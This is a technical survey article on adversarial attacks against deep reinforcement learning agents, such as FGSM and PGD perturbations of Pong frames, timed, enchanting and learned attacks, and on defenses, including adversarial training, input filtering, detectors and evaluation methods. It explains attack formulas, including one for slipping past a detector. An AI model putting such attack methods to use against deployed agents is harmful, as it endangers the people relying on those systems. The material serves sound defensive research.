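# Defenses against adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

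## How deep reinforcement learning agents work and how they are attacked

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. The method has produced agents that beat people at Atari games and Go, walk in simulated bodies and steer real cars. An adversarial attack on such an agent is a deliberate manipulation, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the agent fail. Researchers began publishing these attacks in 2017, and defenses followed. Some defenses harden the network or its training data, some treat the input before it reaches the network, and some add a separate model that flags attacks or overrides the agent's actions. How well a defense works depends on what the agent computes and where the attacker can interfere.

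### An agent that plays Pong

Pong, Atari's video table tennis game, is simple enough to illustrate all the terms needed here. Each side moves a paddle up and down, a player who misses the ball gives the opponent a point, and the first to 21 wins. An agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and +21.

The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, which in a game like Pong includes the positions of the paddles and the ball and the ball's velocity. The *observation* is what the agent receives. In the usual Atari set-up, this is the last four screens, converted to gray and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with each brightness value between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The agent receives four screens because a single one would show the ball's position but not its direction. Much of the literature uses "state" for both things, which is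 harmless when there is no attacker. The distinction matters under attack because an attacker can change the observation without moving the ball.

At each time step the agent picks an *action*, such as up or down, and the game hands back a *reward*: +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, 0 the rest of the time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one whole game. Training algorithms usually discount it,

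r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

with a factor γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. In Pong, the Q-values of up and down are almost the same when the ball is far from the paddle, since the agent has plenty of time to correct a mistake, but they can differ by a whole point when the ball is about to go past.

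A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, rewards R, discount γ and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′. The algorithms differ in what they learn. A DQN (deep Q-network) learns the Q-value of every action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns the action probabilities directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far one update can move the policy. TRPO and A3C, two older algorithms that appear below, also learn action probabilities directly.

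### How a tiny change flips an action

Take an agent that reads only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that the gap between its values for "up" and "down" is

g = x₁ − 1.5·x₂.

At (0.5, 0.3) the gap is 0.05, so the agent moves up. An attacker may change each input by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the gap by ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by another 1.5ε, so the attacker can reduce the gap by up to 2.5ε. The action flips once ε exceeds 0.02. With ε = 0.03, the inputs become (0.47, 0.33), the gap becomes −0.025, and the agent moves down. The attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight to choose these changes.

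The attack is stronger against agents with more than two inputs, because the damage is ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights and so grows with every input. If all 28,224 inputs of the Pong agent had weights of equal size, a perturbation with every sign chosen against the agent would shift the gap 168 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, because random changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but such attacks can still do much more damage to them than random noise. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a Pong DQN with perturbations of at most ε = 0.0002 per pixel. Random noise left its score at a perfect 21, while an attack that followed the gradient lowered it to −10.

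The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) extends the two-input calculation to a whole network. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues devised it for image classifiers in 2014. It needs a loss J that rises as the action the policy prefers becomes less probable. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction that hurts most, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

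x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

In the example, the gradient has signs (−, +), so one step gives (0.5 − ε, 0.3 + ε), the same change worked out by hand. The method needs a modification for a DQN, because a DQN's policy picks the action with the largest Q-value. A slight change of input usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function when computing the attack. The agent itself still picks the action with the largest Q-value.

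FGSM treats the network as a straight line near the input. Where the network bends, one big step can overshoot or head the wrong way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps instead, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ))).

PGD is no stronger than FGSM against the linear two-input agent because both produce the same perturbation. It makes a considerable difference against networks trained to resist attack, and Sun and colleagues switched from FGSM to 30 PGD steps of size ε/10 when they attacked such agents.

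Policies may be easier to fool than image classifiers, for which these attacks were first developed. Sun and colleagues compared a DQN trained on Pong with a classifier of similar architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They picked a wrong output at random and ran 100 PGD steps with ε = 0.005 to force it. The attack succeeded 15% of the time on the classifier and 100% of the time on the DQN. Their explanation is that a classifier's training loss pushes the score of the right label well above the others, whereas a DQN is trained only to predict returns accurately, which doesn't push its Q-values apart. This is plausible, but the percentages come from one game and one classifier and will not carry over to other pairs. In Pong, most of the Q-values really are close together because most single moves hardly matter, so an action that is easy to flip may also be one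 that does little harm when wrong.

### The 2017 attacks on Atari policies

Most later work builds on *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* by Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017). They trained policies on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three that came within 80% of the best score. They then applied FGSM to every observation the trained policy received and averaged the undiscounted return over ten games. Comparing the return without an attack (the *clean return*) with the return under attack (the *attacked return*) has been the standard measure since.

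All the policies were vulnerable. With ε = 0.001, the attacks in many cases cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one gray level in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels spaced about 0.004 apart. Saving the attacked frame as a normal image file would erase it. The result shows how sensitive the networks are to tiny changes, but it is less striking as a threat, because an attacker limited to changes this small has to write directly into the numbers that the network reads, after the image processing. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might one day mislead a self-driving car's policy, but they did not test any physical attack.

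They also tried other ways of measuring the budget. The rule "no pixel may change by more than ε" is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. A limit on the ℓ₁ norm caps the total change instead, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. For ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white. At equal ε, the ℓ₁ limit allowed the most damaging attacks. In Pong, the computed perturbation was a fake ball below the real one.

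The attacks described so far are *white-box*, meaning the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute its gradients. Huang and colleagues also tested two *black-box* cases, in which the attacker lacks those weights and trains a substitute policy on the same game. In the easier case, the attacker knows the victim's training algorithm and architecture but not its random starting weights. In the harder case, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either. Perturbations computed on the substitute still worked on the victim, though they were less effective when the attacker knew less. Even in the harder case, they significantly reduced the return in most games, and with the ℓ₁ budget they were nearly as effective as perturbations computed with the victim's own weights.

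Accounts differ on whether this was the first demonstration. Huang and colleagues claim to be the first to attack a policy that has finished training, and say that an earlier 2017 report by Behzadan and Munir concerned interference with training. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, credit Behzadan and Munir with first showing that DQNs are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, reports FGSM attacks on an A3C agent for Pong and describes this work and that of Huang and colleagues as concurrent and independent. Several groups found the same weakness within months and with little effort, because attacks designed for classifiers worked almost unchanged.

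### Five axes for sorting attacks

An attacker can change more than the observation. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, action, model or reward. The survey by Schott and colleagues also covers changes to the environment's dynamics. Attacks on the same component can differ in when the attacker acts, what they know, what they want, and at which steps the attack happens.

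| Axis | Value | A named attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Observation | FGSM attack | Alters the frames on their way to the network |
| | Environment | Adversarial policy | Trains an opponent whose legal moves make one particular victim fail |
| | Action | Look-ahead action space attack | Alters the commands the policy sends out, planning over several coming steps |
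| | Reward | Policy poisoning | Falsifies the rewards during training |
| | Model | Backdoor | Plants behavior in the network that appears only when a trigger is present |
| Time | Training | Policy induction attack | Perturbs what a DQN observes while it is still learning |
| | Deployment | Maximal action difference attack | Perturbs a finished policy's input so that its action probabilities shift as far as possible |
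| Knowledge | White-box | FGSM on the victim's own gradients | Uses the victim's weights |
| | Black-box | Transfer attack | Computes the perturbation on a substitute policy |
| Goal | Lower return | MinQ attack | Steers the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value |
| | Reach a chosen state | Enchanting attack | Lures the agent step by step to a target |
| | Install a chosen policy | Policy poisoning | Picks false rewards that make the attacker's policy look best |
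| Timing | Every step | Uniform attack | Perturbs each observation in the episode |
| | Selected steps | Strategically timed attack | Waits for the moments that matter |

Every attack can be classified on all five axes. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, for example, a white-box attacker alters the agent's observations at every step during deployment to lower the return. The axes are not independent, since an attacker who wants to install a lasting policy generally needs access to the training process.

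Observation and action attacks are also more similar than they appear in the table. Sun and colleagues point out that showing the agent a false observation s̃ in state s has the same effect as replacing its action probabilities π(· | s) with π(· | s̃). Both attacks therefore change the policy that the agent in effect follows. An observation attack is more limited, however, because it can produce only the responses that the network gives to some input within the attacker's budget. If the network responds the same way to all those inputs, the attacker cannot change the agent's behavior. Changing the network cannot give the same protection against an action attack that alters the commands after they leave the network.

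Timing is the axis that image classification has no counterpart for, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explored it first. Their *strategically timed attack* computes at each step how strongly the policy prefers its favorite action to its least favorite,

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

and strikes only when c(s) reaches a threshold. (For a DQN they turn the Q-values into probabilities first.) In their Pong illustration, a perturbation at frame 25, with the ball far away, changes nothing in the score. A perturbation at frame 84, with the ball close to the paddle, turns up into down and the agent misses. When the attack does strike, it pushes the agent toward the action it likes least instead of toward just any wrong one.

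Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games and found that attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. They argue that a rarer attack is harder to notice, which is reasonable, but they ran no detector, and a quarter of the steps is still a lot. They also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong, which is one of the games where Huang and colleagues found DQN especially weak. The two groups computed the perturbations differently, so a ranking of algorithms by robustness may partly reflect how well a particular attack suits each one.

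The *enchanting attack* is more ambitious and tries to steer the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. It needs a model that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted last frame is closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. This produces a plan that would lead to the target if the agent followed it. The attacker then perturbs the current frame to make the agent take the plan's first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Because the attacker replans after each action, one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack.

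In three of the five games, this attack reached the target more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by letting the game run under random actions and recording where it ended up, which guarantees that the targets are reachable but does not select harmful ones. They counted a hit when the final image was close enough to the target image, but comparing whole images gives little weight to something as small as a ball. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent through a chain of false observations, but they did not test the harder task of steering it into a particular accident.

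### The state-adversarial MDP

An ordinary MDP has no place for someone who tampers with observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied one with the *state-adversarial MDP*, or SA-MDP, and most later work on observation attacks uses their definition. An SA-MDP is a tuple

(S, A, B, R, p, γ),

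where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and R, p and γ are the rewards, transition probabilities and discount as before. The new element B assigns to each state s a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in its place. Usually B(s) contains everything within ε of s in some norm. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them, so that ν(s) ∈ B(s). The agent then draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment moves on from the true state, according to p(s′ | s, a), and pays the true reward. In Pong, the screen lies and the ball does not.

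This sets the SA-MDP apart from two older models with similar names. In a *robust MDP*, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be less favorable than expected, as when a robot is heavier than it was in simulation. In a two-player game, both players see the true state, and the opponent's moves change it.

The value of a policy π under an adversary ν is the expected discounted return when the agent acts on ν's false observations. An *optimal adversary* for π, written ν*, makes that value as low as possible in every state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is fixed in advance, is deterministic, and looks only at the current state. Most attacks on trained policies meet these assumptions, but the theory does not cover an attacker who adapts to the history of the game.

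A three-state example from the same work illustrates how much damage an attack can do. In each state the agent can stay or move on. It earns 1 for leaving the first state and 1 for staying in the second or third. With γ = 0.99, the best policy leaves the first state and then stays put, which gives every state a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker who can show the agent any state in place of the true one can reduce this value to 0. The attacker shows the second state when the agent is in the first, so the agent stays, and shows the first state when the agent is in the second or third, so the agent moves on and never earns a reward. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of only 50, but the attack doesn't lower it because the agent's behavior does not depend on what it sees.

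An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues use the same example to prove that an SA-MDP may not, at least among policies that depend only on the current observation, so a defender may have to decide which states to protect. An agent that always stays has a value of 100 in the second and third states under any attack, and 0 in the first. The agent that tosses a coin has a value of 50 in each. To guarantee 100 in the second state, an agent has to stay whatever it observes, which gives it 0 in the first.

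*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates two weaknesses. The network can misread a slightly altered input, and the policy can be fragile even when the agent reads its input perfectly. The paper illustrates the second weakness with an agent that crosses a grid of squares and has its actions stored in a plain table, with no neural network. An attacker who may only report a neighboring square in place of the true one can make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. Smoothing the network does not address this second weakness.

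### Why the worst attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem

How does one find ν*? Suppose the policy is fixed, as it is once training has ended, and look at the game from the attacker's chair. The attacker observes the true state s and picks a false one, ŝ. The agent's network responds to ŝ in a fixed way, the game responds to the agent in a fixed way, and a new state arrives with probability

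p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).

When the agent earns r, the attacker scores −r. So there are states, actions (the choice of ŝ), transition probabilities and rewards, which is all that an MDP consists of. The victim has simply become part of the attacker's environment. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy in this new MDP is the optimal adversary in the old SA-MDP; a large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the attacker within budget. Two things follow at once from standard theory. A worst attack on a fixed policy exists, and it does not need to randomize. The agent's value V under that attack satisfies

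V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

The last term, γ·V(s′), makes attacking an agent different from fooling a classifier. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, but an agent's wrong move changes its next observation and leaves it in a worse position, where the attacker can act again. In Pong, placing the paddle one step too low loses no reward immediately, but if the attacker pushes it one step lower on each of the next few frames, eventually no correct move can reach the ball. The errors together lose the point, although each one had a reward of zero.

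FGSM and its relatives ignore that term. They try to make the current action worse at each step, which can be a poor way to reduce the total reward. Suppose that going right at a junction gives a reward of 4 and ends the game, while going left leads to a second junction where the reward is either 10 or 0. Without interference, the agent goes left and then gets the 10. An attacker who always turns the agent away from its best action sends it right at the first junction, so it still gets 4. If the attacker plans ahead, it can let the agent go left and interfere only at the second junction, leaving it with 0. Sun and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the step-by-step attack is not always the strongest.

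If the worst attack is a reinforcement learning problem, one can train an attacker with the same algorithms that train agents. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2021, with PPO on both sides, on simulated walking robots. The four-legged Ant earned 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, which in practice meant that Ant stood still. The learned attacker, with the same budget of ε = 0.15, got it down to −872, because Ant was now walking *backwards*. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, went from 7,117 to 489 and then to −660 in the same way. The learned attacker never needs the victim's gradients, only the chance to run it many times, so keeping the weights secret is not much protection. (Training an agent against such a learned adversary is also one of the main defenses.)

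The method has trouble with images because the attacker's action is an entire false observation, which contains 111 numbers for Ant but thousands for an Atari screen. Trial and error makes almost no progress in a space that large. When Sun and colleagues trained such an attacker against their Pong DQN, the agent still scored 20. Their own attack, PA-AD, has two parts. One uses reinforcement learning to choose, from a handful of actions, the one the agent should take next to do the most long-term damage. The other uses the network's gradients to compute a perturbation that makes the agent take that action, so PA-AD requires white-box access.

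With ε = 0.0002, PA-AD lowered the Pong agent's score to −21, the minimum possible, while the step-by-step attack had lowered it to −10. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, PA-AD with ε = 0.0005 cut the agent's score from about 46,000 to 0, while the best step-by-step attack left it at nearly 6,000. Planning does not always help this much. In Seaquest, the DQN agent scored almost the same under PA-AD (2,304) as under the best of the simpler attacks (2,337), and on HalfCheetah the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues did more damage than PA-AD (−660 against −356). The theory guarantees that a worst attack exists, but a given training run may not find it. For most agents, the attacked return that a paper reports is therefore the worst anyone has achieved so far, and the true worst case may be lower.

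## How defenses are grouped and how they are tested

The three families of defense differ in where the defender intervenes. For the Pong agent, hardening changes the policy or its training, and input treatment cleans each screen before it reaches the policy. A detector or guard model monitors for attacks and, when it detects one, raises an alarm or takes over the paddle.

Hardening requires access to the training process and often a lot of computing, but a hardened policy usually runs as fast as an ordinary one. Input treatment and detectors can protect a policy that its owner cannot retrain, but they add computation at every step. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, see the resulting delay as a drawback in a car, which has to react in real time. They also claim that some defenses based on regularization (a training penalty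 on how strongly the policy reacts to small input changes) or distillation (training a second network to imitate the first) add no overhead even in training. That is hard to accept for distillation, which by definition trains an extra network.

### Where the three families come from

The division comes from computer vision, where its form was slightly different. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) divided defenses into those that modify the training or the input, those that modify the network, and those that use add-ons to the network. This put adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks, in the same class as JPEG compression of the input, even though only adversarial training changes the network's weights.

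*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) groups defenses by whether they modify the model, modify the input to remove the perturbation, or add external modules, mainly detectors. It credits this grouping to Akhtar and Mian but moves adversarial training into the class for modified models. The three families here match the 2021 version. The survey also discusses certified defenses separately because they share an aim, although most of them modify the model. A certificate is a guarantee that a defense may come with, and it doesn't determine where the defense intervenes.

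Akhtar and Mian drew a second distinction that matters more for agents than for classifiers. A "complete defense" tries to get the right answer despite the attack, while a "detection only" method flags the input so the system can reject it. Rejecting a photograph is often acceptable because a person can look at it later. The Pong agent must act in the next frame even if its input is flagged, so it needs a fallback action as well as a detector.

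### How the reinforcement learning literature sorts defenses

An early survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, from 2019, groups defenses by whether they modify the input, the objective function or the network structure. It puts adversarial training under modified input, as Akhtar and Mian did. It also puts methods that penalize the network's input gradients there, although such a penalty is part of the training objective. Its class for network structure combines distillation, a detector attached to the network, and denoisers that clean an image before it reaches the network. Most of the methods it describes come from work on image classifiers.

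*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) groups defenses into only two classes. Data-driven defenses filter out adversarial samples, add them to the training data, or project inputs into fewer dimensions. Learner robustification stabilizes the learning itself, for instance with ideas from robust statistics.

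Demontis and colleagues group defenses by when they act. Proactive defenses prepare the policy during training, reactive ones detect or correct an attack once it occurs, and hybrids do both. Their survey, since revised to cover 86 studies, has a table of defenses with 37 entries. Of these, 26 are proactive, 8 reactive and 3 hybrid, so most of the research has gone into proactive defenses. Adversarial training appears in 18 of the 37 entries, alone or in combination.

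Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, detection and distillation as training strategies, although a defender can add a detector to a trained policy. They write that they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, but Ilahi and colleagues published a survey of attacks and countermeasures in 2020, and Schott and colleagues published one of attacks and adversarial training in 2024. Survey writers may group defenses differently partly because they overlook each other's work.

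In their survey of multi-agent systems, Standen, Kim and Szabo sort defenses by attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the agent. This helps a designer who has a particular threat in mind, but it gives little information about how a defense works.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Hardening | Input treatment | Detector or guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian | What changes | Modified training; modified network | Modified input, in one class with modified training | Network add-on; some detectors under modified network |
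| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | What changes | Modified model | Modified input | External module |
| The 2019 survey | What changes | Adversarial training (under modified input); modified objective; distillation (under network structure) | Transformations (under modified input); denoisers (under network structure) | Attached detector (under network structure) |
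| Han and colleagues | Data or learner | Adversarial training (data-driven); learner robustification | Projection into fewer dimensions (data-driven) | Filtering (data-driven) |
| Demontis and colleagues | When it acts | Mostly proactive | Reactive: sanitization | Reactive: detection |
| Wu and colleagues | Technique | Adversarial training; competitive training; robust learning; distillation | None of the five classes | Detection |
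| Standen, Kim and Szabo | Route of attack | Spread over the classes | Spread over the classes | Spread over the classes |

Classifications differ most on adversarial training, the most common defense. The 2019 survey counts it as a change to the input, Han and colleagues as a use of data, and Wu and colleagues as a separate class. Each choice is defensible because the method changes the training examples, which then change the weights. But once the agent is in operation, the defense leaves its observations unaltered and only the policy differs, so adversarial training belongs with hardening. Sources also disagree about what the term covers. Wu and colleagues keep it apart from competitive training, while Demontis and colleagues list game-theoretic training separately but then call it a form of adversarial training.

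### Borderline methods

Because many input treatments are themselves neural networks, it helps to classify an added model by its output. A model that gives the original policy a cleaned observation is an input treatment, while one that produces an alarm or an action is a detector or guard model. By this rule, a method that detects a suspicious observation and then repairs it counts as input treatment, because the original policy still chooses the action. A test of such a method still has to count the detector's mistakes.

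Smoothing could be classed as either an input treatment or a change of policy. It adds random noise to the observation and bases the action on the policy's responses to the noisy versions, which resembles an input treatment. It can equally be called a change of policy because, as Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) note in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, the certificate covers the new, smoothed policy and not the original one.

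Some defenses are also hard to sort by time. In 2017, Lin and a different group of colleagues built a detector that predicts the next frame and checks whether the policy would act differently on the prediction than on the frame it received. Demontis and colleagues list it as both reactive and hybrid, the latter because it can also suggest a corrected action. Under the rule above, it is an added model.

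The inversion defense of Han and colleagues combines repair with training. Their agent protects a simulated computer network with 100 nodes and 172 links, and it receives a reading of whether each node is compromised. An attacker falsifies a few of these readings while the agent is still learning. The defender tries reversing each node's reading in turn, keeps the reversals that most raise the Q-value of the action that looks best, and trains the agent on the corrected observation. Under the strongest attack tested, the intruder captured the critical server in almost every experiment without the defense, and in fewer than 30% on average with it. The defense belongs with hardening because it repairs observations in order to train a better policy. Demontis and colleagues classify it as reactive, even though they define reactive defenses as ones that operate during testing or deployment.

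### Clean return, attack strength and the choice of attacker

Chen and colleagues give a good example of why one number is not enough. They tested ordinary PPO and three methods that aim to resist observation attacks on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. SA-PPO penalizes large reactions to small input changes, ATLA-PPO trains against a learned attacker, and WocaR-PPO trains with an estimate of the worst case. The table gives each policy's average discounted return without an attack and under the most damaging of four attacks at each budget.

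| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 336.7 | 168.0 | 100.3 | 22.3 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 348.8 | 348.0 | 339.7 | 337.8 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 313.1 | 243.7 | 173.8 | 86.6 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 324.8 | 322.6 | 300.9 | 287.0 |

Without an attack, all three defended policies earned 18 to 25% less undiscounted reward per episode than PPO. At ε = 0.05, PPO's reward fell far more than that of ATLA-PPO or WocaR-PPO but remained higher than both. At ε = 0.10, PPO earned the least of the four. A paper that tested only one attack budget could therefore rank PPO above or below ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO, depending on the budget. Reporting only the size of the drop would omit PPO's higher starting reward.

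The choice of attack matters just as much. At ε = 0.20, random noise lowered ATLA-PPO's return by only 5%, while PA-AD, the learned attack described earlier, lowered it by 75%. For WocaR-PPO at ε = 0.10, however, the simpler maximal action difference attack did slightly more damage than PA-AD. Every serious test should include a learned attacker, but its training can fail to find the most damaging attack, so it is safest to run several attacks and report the lowest return.

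Training is also random, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies that differ in skill and robustness. Testing one policy for more episodes gives a better estimate for that policy but doesn't show how another training run would turn out. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm from four random seeds on each robot. On HalfCheetah, PPO's reward per episode was 5,275 ± 1,586 and SA-PPO's was 4,320 ± 611, where the second figure is the reported spread. With spreads this large, comparing one trained policy from each algorithm could easily mislead. PPO's lead over ATLA-PPO at ε = 0.05 calls for the same caution because it is smaller than the spread of either result. PPO's collapse at larger budgets is much too big for this variation to explain.

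For detectors, Demontis and colleagues ask testers to also measure false alarms, missed attacks, response time and how well the agent recovers after an attack begins. A false alarm rate that sounds low can still hurt performance when an agent acts many times per episode. At 1% per step, an episode of 1,000 steps contains ten false alarms on average, and the clean return will fall if each one stops a car or hands control to a cruder policy. Testers should therefore measure the clean return with the whole defense running.

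### Adaptive attacks

The designer of an adaptive attack knows the defense and plans around it. In computer vision, some defenses looked effective until researchers tested them with such attacks. Akhtar and Mian describe how JPEG compression reversed much of the damage that FGSM did to classifiers, but other researchers later produced adversarial images that survive compression. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that defeated another defense, defensive distillation.

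How an attacker adapts depends on the defense. Against a hardened policy, the attacker has to compute perturbations from the new weights, or train a new attacker against them. Reusing perturbations made for the old policy tests very little. Against an input treatment T, the attacker looks for a false observation x̃ that raises the loss after treatment,

J(T(x̃)),

instead of the loss J(x̃) without it. If T is random, the attacker averages over many random draws so that the perturbation works for most of them. Athalye and colleagues used this idea on a physical object. They averaged over angles and distances, and printed a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from many viewpoints.

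A detector gives the attacker a second goal. If D(x̃) is the detector's alarm score, the attacker can maximize

J(x̃) − λ·D(x̃)

within the budget, where λ sets how much damage to give up in return for staying hidden. A detector that catches every ordinary FGSM perturbation may catch few of these.

A more general test uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the complete system, without computing a gradient through any part of it. The policy, its filter and its detector can together serve as the attacker's environment, just as a policy alone can, provided that all of them stay fixed. If the filter keeps information from earlier frames, that memory becomes part of the state, and the attacker may need to take it into account.

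Han and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on their inversion defense. They tested it when the defender guesses the number of false readings wrongly and when there is no attack, and it held up fairly well in both cases. The defense takes the action that looks best according to the falsified readings, then searches for corrections that favor that action. An attacker who knew this might choose readings that make a harmful action look best, and the search would then reinforce the mistake. An adaptive test is needed because it is unknown whether this attack would work in practice.

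### Which perturbations to allow

An agent's return under attack depends on B(s), the set of allowed false observations. Most papers define this set by applying the same limit ε to every number the agent reads. This is at least consistent for images, where every number is a brightness. But a robot's readings are lengths, angles and speeds, so a change of size ε can be harmless in one reading and ruinous in another.

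Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that reads 11 numbers. Their PPO policy earned a reward of 3,548 without interference. They added a constant 0.4 to one reading at a time. The robot earned 3,584 when the error was in the torso's angle, but only 1,094 when it was in the torso's height and 415 when it was in the torso's angular velocity. A single ε for all 11 readings is either too small to matter much for some of them or large enough to permit very damaging changes to others.

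Their alternative gives every reading i its own limit, which also varies with the state:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| < rᵢ(s) for every i}.

The user picks a tolerance β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return. The method then looks for the largest limits, on average over the states the policy visits, for which no attacker within them can cost the policy more than β. Solving this exactly would require knowing the worst attack and the states it leads to. Chen and colleagues instead use states from runs without an attack, add a penalty for perturbations that change the policy's behavior a lot, and approximate the policy near each state by a quadratic function. This leads to a simple formula,

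rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ measures how quickly the policy's actions get better or worse as reading i changes, Mᵢ is a bound on the curvature that includes the penalty, and κ is a single number, estimated from sample runs, that grows with β. The limits are tight for readings to which the policy is sensitive.

The tolerance β predicts damage better than ε does. On HalfCheetah, attacks at ε = 0.10 reduced discounted return by 1.4 to 253.5 points, depending on the algorithm, while attacks at β = 20 reduced it by 4.2 to 19.9. Over 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and tolerance, the loss from the worst of four attacks stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25 times β in 85%. Some losses were far above the tolerance, such as the 127.7 points ATLA-PPO lost on Hopper at β = 40. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, which Chen and colleagues had to tune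 separately for each robot and algorithm.

An agent can also fail late in an episode while losing little discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. At β = 40, SA-PPO on Hopper lost at most 30.8 points of discounted return, well within the tolerance, but its total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discounting gives too little weight to later rewards and suggest using the average reward instead.

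These sets are better suited to finding a policy's weak points than to comparing defenses. Their limits depend on the policy, so a policy that tolerates larger errors will generally face larger ones, and two defenses never face the same test. A fair comparison needs one set for all policies, based on evidence of what an attacker could do to each sensor. Hardly any such evidence exists for driving. Demontis and colleagues found only two defenses that had been evaluated on driving tasks, one on a straight road and the other at an intersection, and none that had been tried on a real vehicle.

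## Training the policy on attacked observations

The most direct way to harden a policy is to attack its observations during training and let it learn from the results. This works with most training algorithms, but how well it protects the agent depends mainly on the attacks used in training. Researchers started with ready-made attacks in 2017, and in 2021 they began using attackers that learn alongside the agent.

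### Retraining on a fixed attack

Kos and Dawn Song retrained an A3C agent for Pong on perturbed observations, each a single 42 by 42 grayscale image. They first trained the agent on unperturbed frames, then continued training with every frame perturbed by either random noise or FGSM at ε = 0.001 or 0.005. They froze the policy once it played well again. Retraining made the agent resilient to some levels of FGSM, including perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Retraining on random noise also helped if the noise was strong enough, though retraining on FGSM seemed to help more.

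These were preliminary results from one game, and the test used the same type of attack as the training. Kos and Song warned that slower, optimization-based attacks might still succeed. They also shifted a single frame in the direction of the attack and in a random perpendicular direction, and mapped which action the policy chose at each point. The map was divided into small regions with different actions, and retraining seemed to make it more fragmented. The agent had apparently learned to handle FGSM without becoming more robust to perturbations in general.

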